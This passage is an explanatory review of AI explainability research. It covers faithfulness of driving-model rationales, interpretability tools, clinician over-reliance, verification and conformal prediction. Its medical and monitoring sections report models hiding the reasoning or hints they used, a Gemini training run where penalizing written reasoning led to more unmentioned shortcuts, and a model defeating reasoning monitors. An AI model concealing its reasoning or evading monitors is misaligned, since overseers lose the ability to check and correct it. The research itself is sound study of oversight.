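For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted which way the car ended up no better than chance. This may be partly due to the measure. A car that nudges left around a truck can end up on the right without contradicting its text, because it returns to its lane or the road bends right. But it would take many such cases to fully explain the result.

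AutoVLA's text nearly always matched the direction of its path, even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. The text and the path both come from the same images, so they can agree without one causing the other, just as heart rate and deterioration rose together on the made-up ward because infection caused both. Anyone who audited AutoVLA by comparing its text with its driving would therefore trust the text too much.

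In a further test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model had cited, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared edited images for 425 cited objects across three models. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which shows that the text responds to the scene, but the planned path did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path as before. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and do not report how often they occur.

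### Training for consistency

What would make the rationale a real cause? Foutter and colleagues require that overwriting one step change everything after it. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, and the images should have no other route by which to pull it back into its lane. In Pearl's notation, with the decision as the last step of the text,

p(path | do(decision = turn right), images) = p(path | turn right)

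A car could not meet this requirement literally, because the words "turn right" do not specify the curve of the kerb. In a practical version, the text would determine the manoeuvre and the images would supply the geometry. Even that would be a much stronger link between the text and the car's actions than the editing tests showed.

Running such interventions throughout training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues trained for consistency instead. They first had a person compare the reasons Alpamayo gave before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its reasons were no better or were worse. They concluded that rewarding good driving does not reliably improve the model's reasons.

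They then built a critic, a smaller model called Pinocchio, to look for contradictions at five points. It checks whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Google's Gemini labelled the critic's training examples. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human raters between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the check.

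Foutter and colleagues used the critic's scores as part of the reward for a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this model's traces passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The model trained with the critic's scores had an average path error about 4% higher. Gemini also graded the traces in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write traces that Gemini scores highly, rather than better ones.

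The evidence that this training helps in rare emergencies is weak. Foutter and colleagues inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted how often a model's stated reasons and its path both responded for the right cause. This happened in about five scenes (7.6%) with their model and about three (4.6%) with Alpamayo-1.5, a difference they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

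Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for a faithful trace but not sufficient. A model can write a consistent account without using it to calculate the path. It can also earn the reward for consistency by changing its text to fit the path it was going to take anyway. Chembu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5's training included a reward for agreement between reasons and path, yet the model matched its stated direction in only 46% of the scenes that Manalu and colleagues checked.

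Huang and colleagues instead made their model commit to a decision before seeing a list of candidate paths, then pick the path that fits. On 500 difficult scenes, this change alone raised one model's accuracy from 28.1% to 56.6%, and further training raised it to 77.9%. The model's reasons also scored better for "causal faithfulness", but another language model assigned that score by reading the text. Reading the text can show whether the reasons are specific and well grounded in the scene, but not whether they caused the choice, because the model can still use the images when it picks a path.

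### Medical reasons from language models

When doctors ask a language model about a patient, it gives reasons in fluent clinical prose. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it is still unclear whether such models' answers are faithful to the reasoning they display.

Researchers can check whether a model's stated reason is the real one by altering the case. Suppose a model diagnoses a blood clot in the lung and cites the patient's low oxygen. If the diagnosis stays the same when the oxygen is normal, but changes when the researchers delete a remark that a colleague suspects a clot, the stated reason was not the real one. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues had a second language model alter details in medical exam questions, and estimated how much each detail influenced the answers. Some of the explanations were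 misleading about which evidence had mattered.

In a similar test from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Those models are old and the questions were not clinical. Still, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis is a similar kind of hint, and a doctor would want to know if the model had simply adopted that diagnosis.

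Newer models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Penalizing a model for bad reasoning in its text can lead it to stop mentioning that reasoning while still relying on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, penalizing a medical model for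 any explanation that mentions a patient's insurance status could produce a model that uses that status without mentioning it.

A model's written reasoning may be more trustworthy on hard problems than on easy ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model of that name can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This suggests that the model uses the written steps to solve hard tasks. A model may therefore depend on its written steps for a long dose calculation, but not for recognizing a familiar rash or braking for a pedestrian.

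### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the values its neurons take as it processes an input. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To find out whether a network represents the metal marker on a chest X-ray, an engineer records its activations on scans with and without one. Suppose three neurons average (0.8, 0, 0.35) with a marker and (0.2, 0.1, 0.35) without. The difference, (0.6, −0.1, 0), is a direction that represents "marker". The engineer scores a new scan by multiplying each of its activations by the corresponding number in this direction and adding the results. Activations of (0.7, 0, 0.9) score 0.42, which is above the halfway point between the two averages' scores, about 0.3, so the probe classifies the scan as having a marker.

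A probe takes little computation, but it finds only what the engineer chose to test for. It also shows only that the information is present. A network might represent the marker without using it to score the scan for pneumonia.

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google addressed part of this problem in a network that grades diabetic damage from photographs of the retina. They found directions in its internal activity that correspond to the signs doctors look for, then calculated how often a small step in each direction would raise the score for a given grade. For the severe grade, the network was sensitive to the signs that doctors use. For the mild grade, it was also sensitive to a sign more typical of moderate disease, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. A heat map could not have shown which sign the network was responding to. A specialist who saw the results said she would want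 the model to give that sign less weight.

Sparse autoencoders try to find the directions without anyone naming them first. They address the problem that one neuron can take part in several concepts. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations *h* as a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list. Training minimizes

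‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalizes using many features at once. People or other models then look at the inputs that activate each feature and give it a name.

The names given to features have often been too simple. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature labelled "God" that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. Researchers who tried to use features for practical tasks such as detecting lies generally did no better than with simpler methods. Nick Cammarata's finding that most single neurons have one main function may offer another approach. But Mowshowitz points out that Cammarata's 90% figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% quoted for earlier work.

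Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses to produce its output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other and see how the output changes. In the toy hospital network from the beginning, the first patient has neuron outputs of 0.4 and 0.2 and a risk of 60%. The patient with r = 0.3 and s = 0.5 has neuron outputs of zero and a risk of 27%. Copying the first neuron's 0.4 into the second patient's run raises the risk to 55%, while copying the second neuron's 0.2 raises it only to 31%. Most of the difference in risk between the patients therefore passes through the first neuron.

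Patching a network's internal values follows the same logic as editing a driving model's text. It gives stronger evidence than a probe, but a network with billions of parameters has a vast number of places to patch, and the researcher has to choose among them. A patch can also create a combination of values that the network never produces on its own, and the network's response to that combination may reveal little about how it normally works.

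### Inside a driving model

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured how individual objects in a street scene affect Alpamayo 1's planned path and internal activations. They erased one object at a time from 210 scenes and compared the results with the originals. Removing a traffic light moved the path by 0.48 metres on average, more than removing a person (0.46) or a car (0.35). Red lights had more influence than green ones. These results are reassuring, except that in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

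The rankings were also unstable. The model draws its paths partly at random, and when Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. They consider the patterns for whole classes of object reliable, but not the rankings of individual objects, which someone investigating a particular crash would need.

The internal comparison was harder to interpret. For about 17% of the removed objects, activity at the point where the language model feeds into the path planner changed by less than the median, yet the output changed by more than its median. Panda and colleagues infer that some influence bypasses that point. They may be right, but 25% of cases would fall in this group if the two measures were unrelated. Some of the output changes could also be random variation. The researchers compared activations without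 patching them, so they can't say which internal change moved the path.

Panda and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which translates the activity at each layer into the words the model would write if it stopped there. It didn't work. Erasing an object hardly changed the probability of its name, and "bus" even became slightly more probable after the bus was erased. They conclude that the model represents the layout of a scene instead of a list of named objects, and that standard tools for language models do not transfer to it.

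Chembu and colleagues compared the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 with Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model from which NVIDIA developed it. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. On three of their four kinds of question about cause and effect, effective rank averaged between 1.4 and 3.7 across the driving model's last ten layers, compared with 43 to 58 in the general model. Alpamayo-1.5 also answered 37% of all the questions correctly, compared with 71% for Cosmos-Reason-2. The lower rank is consistent with the poorer answers and gives a developer somewhere to look, but it does not show what went wrong in training. Chembu and colleagues suspect the reward for consistency between the model's reasons and its path, but they did not retrain any model without it.

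### The turn towards monitoring

Large AI companies have lowered their ambitions for this kind of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team later did the same. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving easier.

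One such translator is Anthropic's Jacobian lens. It estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect what the model later writes, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to turn the layer's activity into words. Because some positions give very noisy estimates, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity into clusters and learned to discard the bad ones, which recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

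Anthropic runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use. The monitors can catch things the written reasoning leaves out, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. They also need access to the model's activations. A hospital that sends questions to a vendor's model receives only text, so it would have to rely on the vendor to do the monitoring.

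## What explanations do to the people who rely on them

A hospital that cannot see inside a vendor's model depends on its doctors to notice when the model is wrong. Developers offer explanations partly to help with this. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. Explanations have often led people to accept more of the right advice, but have seldom made them better at rejecting the wrong advice.

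### Measuring reliance

Advice can change the outcome only when the person and the model would give different answers. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide alone, show them the model's advice, and let them change their minds. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures for such experiments, which Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

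relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after correct advice / all wrong answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all right answers followed by wrong advice

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. If relative AI reliance is low, people are ignoring help they need, and if relative self-reliance is low, they are over-relying on the model.

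Overall accuracy combines these two kinds of behaviour. Suppose a doctor uses a model to help decide whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. Working separately, the doctor and the model would both be right on 65 scans and both wrong on 10. Only the model would be right on 20, and only the doctor on 5. The hospital then buys a new scanner, and the model gets 25 more scans wrong, all of which the doctor would get right alone. The table compares three doctors, each of whom would get 70 scans right without the model.

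| | Accepts correct advice | Resists wrong advice | Scans right, old scanner | Scans right, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 60% | 80% | 81 | 76 |
| Dr B | 80% | 0% | 81 | 56 |
| Dr C, who always follows the model | 100% | 0% | 85 | 60 |

With the old scanner, Dr A and Dr B are equally accurate and Dr C looks best. With the new one, Dr B and Dr C do worse than they would have alone.

Trust questionnaires are even less informative, because a high score is good only if the model is trustworthy. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that the people who followed a faulty AI's wrong advice most often also tended to rate it more helpful.

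Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes. In some experiments, participants don't give their own answer before seeing the model's advice, and researchers report only how often they follow right and wrong advice. Those figures include cases where the person would have given the same answer without the advice.

### Heat maps on chest X-rays

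In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large test of heat maps in the medical journal *JAMA*. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge from records and chest X-rays whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions.

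Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point benefit would not have made up for the 11.3 points lost.

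The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely if a patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps revealed this fault by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map shows before they can use it to find a mistake.

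*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw the model's score, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on scans with lesions and on scans without, was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the lesion-free scans without heat maps and 77% with them.

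Radiologists with heat maps followed 82.1% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without them. But they overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without heat maps. Hatherley and colleagues cite this study as evidence that explanations help experts overrule a model when it is wrong, but its results do not support that claim.

The study's other experiment does support it. Factory workers at Siemens inspected pictures of electronic products for defects, and heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers with heat maps followed more of the correct predictions (98.6% compared with 93.5%) and overruled more of the wrong ones (96.9% compared with 86.4%). Both groups took about five seconds per picture.

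### Citations and written explanations

A language model can cite sources for its answer, and a doctor can read them and judge whether they support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the model's choice and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's choice, and could then change their own answer.

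The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%. Both figures depended heavily on how the physicians had rated the citations.

| Physician's rating | Switched to the model's correct answer | Kept own correct answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
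| At least one citation supports the model | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation supports the model | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the rest. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. When a citation appeared to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

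The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for the model's. The study had no group without citations, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from them. Some of it may have come from thinking about the question again.

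*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a randomised experiment with 240 members of the public. Participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Short written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

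Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. They accepted more of the correct advice (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts matched, but people still treated a match as confirmation and made little use of a mismatch.

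Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. Even those who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI. An explanation that only makes such people more compliant will improve their results, as long as the AI remains as accurate.

Reasoning traces may have a similar effect. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that text resembling a person's careful thinking makes a model look competent enough to defer to. They want to discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. But they do not test their argument experimentally, and Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that people who stopped asking would also lose some correct advice.

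### The wider evidence from medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. For each outcome, the table counts only the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
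| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The quality of this evidence is poor. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only about 15% at low risk. About two thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians.

The count for diagnostic decisions also overstates how useful explanations were, because some studies compared an AI with explanations to no AI at all. In one study that the review counts as an improvement, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the heat maps prompted were wrong.

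Several of the more rigorous studies found no benefit or some harm. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the researchers added detail to the explanations. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heat maps for real patients' chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. However, another study of clinical use, at three centres, reported a significant improvement.

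Ud Din and colleagues also discuss a 92-radiologist experiment that they left out of their count because people, not an AI, had designed the explanations. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance in that experiment either, even with added numerical details.

Clinicians may not examine an AI's explanations more closely when its recommendations are unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations in those cases than when the recommendations were safe.

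### Why the results differ

The Siemens workers had a photograph of a faultless product beside each picture they inspected. If the heat map highlighted an empty socket, they could check the same spot in the photograph to see whether a part was missing. Radiologists have no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion, unless an earlier scan exists. A heat map can show them where a shadow is, but they still have to decide what it is. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Senoner and colleagues' two experiments. It also fits earlier research, cited by Mishra and colleagues, which found that reliance depends more on whether people can check a claim for themselves than on whether they get an explanation.

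An explanation can also lead people to check less of the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, but with one only 55% to 57% did. The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, which ranged from 32% to 39% across groups. Access to the documents may have prevented the explanations from doing harm, but the experiment had no group without documents to test this.

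To expose an error, an explanation also has to look different when the model is wrong. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants caught mistakes because the explanation did not match the documents. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers specifically. A heat map gives no such warning if the model's output is wrong but based on the right part of the lung.

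Expertise helps people recognize a bad explanation only if it is the right kind. Most of the clinicians in Jabbour's study were general hospital staff, not radiologists, and may not have realized that a highlighted spine was a reason to distrust a pneumonia score. The used-car buyers were less accurate than the AI, so they often rejected good advice. The radiologists found many more lesions than their AI (90.4% compared with 71.4%), but heat maps still did not help them overrule it.

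### Designs that reduce over-reliance

One approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, a term that also covers measures such as making people wait thirty seconds for the advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research found that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. That effort is a serious drawback in an emergency department, where doctors already say they are overwhelmed with information.

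Deciding first is not enough by itself either. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did so, and most still gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to contradict it. But recording a first answer also lets a hospital calculate both reliance measures for its own staff once it knows the right diagnoses.

Explanations can also show evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of justifying a single answer. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed a trial in which this improved ten clinicians' accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the AI's reliability. In another trial, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Of the studies in the review that directly measured safety, only these two found an improvement. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because they make doctors compare alternatives instead of looking passively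 at a highlighted area.

Examples can also mislead people. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature attributions. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. A hospital should therefore test examples on cases where the model is wrong before assuming they make its doctors more careful.

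Warnings are the easiest option to implement. Vicente and Matute asked people to judge whether images of coloured cells showed a fictitious disease. An AI's advice was wrong on a sixth of the images, all of the same type. In the first experiment, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of these images. The figure was 20% for students who read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and 13% for those who read that 20% were wrong. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

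In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut these errors from about 30% to about 17%. The benefit lasted after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had seen the warning then repeated the AI's mistake 14% of the time, compared with about 28% for people who had not. But a third experiment found that people who were warned and used a faulty AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

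The task was easy enough that participants rarely needed the AI, so the experiments cannot show whether a warning would also lead doctors to reject correct advice on difficult cases.

### Grid operators and drivers

None of these experiments involved grid operators or drivers. The trial in which three energy specialists used an explanation assistant tested whether they could answer questions about a forecast, but not whether they would reject a wrong forecast.

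Someone supervising an automated car could not use any design that adds a delay in an emergency. A warning before the journey would still be possible, but a classification task of about 14 minutes provides little evidence about whether such a warning would keep a driver alert for hours.

Grid operators are in a better position for some tasks, such as reviewing a power-flow result, because they can check the power balance or run a conventional solver, much as the Siemens workers could look at their reference photograph. An explanation that points to a particular substation might help them find an error. They have nothing comparable to check a demand forecast against, so an explanation might only make them more willing to accept it. Grid companies could test this by inserting wrong recommendations into training exercises and counting how often operators reject them, with and without explanations.

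## Limiting behaviour without explaining it: verification, uncertainty and runtime monitors

An engineer who doubts a network's power-flow result can check it against a conventional solver without knowing how the network reached its answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating black-box models in general this way. Qualified experts would test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify its performance, which would replace giving users post-hoc explanations. Patients already take prescription drugs without understanding the pharmacology, because they rely on certified doctors and pharmacists.

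Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explaining a black box with a second, simpler model is self-defeating. If the simpler model matches the black box completely, the black box is no longer opaque and nobody needs the second model. If it doesn't, users need a third model to explain how the first two differ, and so on without end. The claim that users need a third model is weak, because engineers can measure how often two models disagree without explaining why. A better argument is that explanations often make people accept more advice, including wrong advice, as happened in several of the experiments on doctors.

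But those experiments also count against relying on experts to check outputs, since many doctors failed to reject wrong answers even with the evidence in front of them. In a moving car, no expert has time to check. The proposal therefore depends heavily on automated checks.

### Proving limits on a network's output

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Engineers must first write down the property they want to prove, such as "if *x* is between 0 and 1 and *y* is between 0.5 and 1, the output never exceeds 2".

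The basic technique is bound propagation. For example, a single neuron might compute h = max(0, 2x − y) with those input ranges. The term 2x lies between 0 and 2, and −y between −1 and −0.5, so their sum lies between −1 and 1.5. The neuron changes negative sums to zero, so its output lies in [0, 1.5], which proves the property for this neuron. In a larger network, the verifier uses this range as an input range for the next layer and repeats the calculation.

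The range is exact for one neuron, but ranges get looser in deeper networks because the calculation ignores the fact that neurons share inputs, and each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes *g* = max(0, 2*x*), which lies in [0, 2], and the next layer outputs *h* − *g*. The two ranges alone allow any value from −2 to 1.5. But *h* is 1.5 only when *x* is 1, and *g* is 0 only when *x* is 0, so *h* − *g* cannot reach 1.5. Its true range is −1 to 0.

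A verifier can tighten these bounds by branching, which means splitting the problem into cases. To prove that h − g never exceeds 1, it can split the range of *x* at 0.5. In the lower half, *h* is at most 0.5 and *g* is at least 0. In the upper half, *h* is at most 1.5 and *g* is at least 1. The difference is at most 0.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. Verifiers can also branch on whether a neuron is active. The best ones bound each neuron with a linear function of its inputs, which preserves some of the dependencies between neurons that plain ranges lose.

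Repeated splitting can produce a huge number of cases, but the verifier can drop a whole group as soon as the bounds show that no case in it violates the property. The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit. For the toy hospital network, an engineer could try to prove that a larger oxygen shortfall never lowers the estimated risk. The verifier would find a counterexample, such as the patient whose estimated risk fell from 35% to 31%.

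### What verifiers can handle

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. One was that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

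Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks at the 2026 competition for such tools, with a limit of 116 seconds per check (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Across the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108.

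The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the checks on it allowed only one pixel to change. Guarantees that cover changes to the whole image are much harder to obtain. One image classifier, trained to be easy to verify, was right on 57% of test images. A verifier could prove for only 35% of the test images that the classifier would stay right if every pixel could change by up to 3% of its range.

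Verifiers are software too and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

### Worst cases on the grid

Power grids suit formal verification because engineers already express the limits on voltages, generators and lines as numbers. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 checks on networks that approximate optimal power flow. The checks covered variations around demand patterns that had a workable solution.

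In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) sought guarantees for a much wider range, with each load anywhere from 60% to 100% of its nominal value. They trained networks to predict voltages on grids with 57 to 793 connection points. For each grid, they trained one network in the usual way and another with an extra penalty based on the worst violation that bound propagation could not rule out. Physics-informed training, by contrast, usually penalizes violations only on the training examples.

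The table shows how far voltages could go beyond their permitted range, as a percentage of normal voltage.

| Connection points | Usual training: proven limit | With extra penalty: worst in 5,000 tests | With extra penalty: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

The 5,300% is the smallest limit the verifier could prove in the time allowed, and the network may never reach it. The true worst case lies between the test result and the proven limit, and for an operator a gap between 5% and 35% is far too wide. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may need to come down before widespread use. But on the smallest grid they proved that no pattern of demand in the range would make the network overload a line, which no number of tests could have shown. The proof applies only to the grid as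 they modelled it, so engineers would need a new one if a line went out of service.

### What nobody can specify

Nobody can write a similar property for "this is a pedestrian", because it would require a mathematical definition of which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. An engineer who had that definition could use it as the detector.

Verification of vision systems therefore usually starts from one labelled image and checks whether the output stays the same under small changes. In one of the competition's benchmarks, those changes correspond to moving a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same pedestrian one step later.

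Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. One benchmark uses a generator with five inputs, including the distance to a vehicle ahead. The verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly for every image the generator can produce from a given range of inputs. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 checks, and 12 of the answers were counterexamples. A proof would still not show that the generated images resemble real roads.

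A proof requires a definition of what counts as wrong. Grid engineers often have such a definition but radiologists usually don't, which is a serious problem for a general policy of checking AI systems instead of explaining them.

### Margins of error with a guarantee

Developers who can't specify the right answer can still measure how wrong a model tends to be. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to turn a single output into a range or set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate.

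In the split version, developers set aside some calibration cases that they did not use for training, and give each an error score, such as the size of the forecast error. For *n* cases and a coverage of 1 − α, they take the *k*th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 cases and 90% coverage, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the range. If that error is 400 megawatts and the model forecasts demand of 12,000 megawatts, the range is 11,600 to 12,400 megawatts.

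The reasoning is simple. If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. In general,

P(true value is in the range) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, however opaque. For a diagnosis, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 50% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 15% for chronic lung disease would get a set containing pneumonia and heart failure.

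The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new scanner or a change of season can break this assumption.

#### Coverage for one patient

A 90% guarantee is an average over patients. If the predicted ranges contain the true value for 95% of 900 stable patients and 45% of 100 critically ill ones, the overall figure is still 90%.

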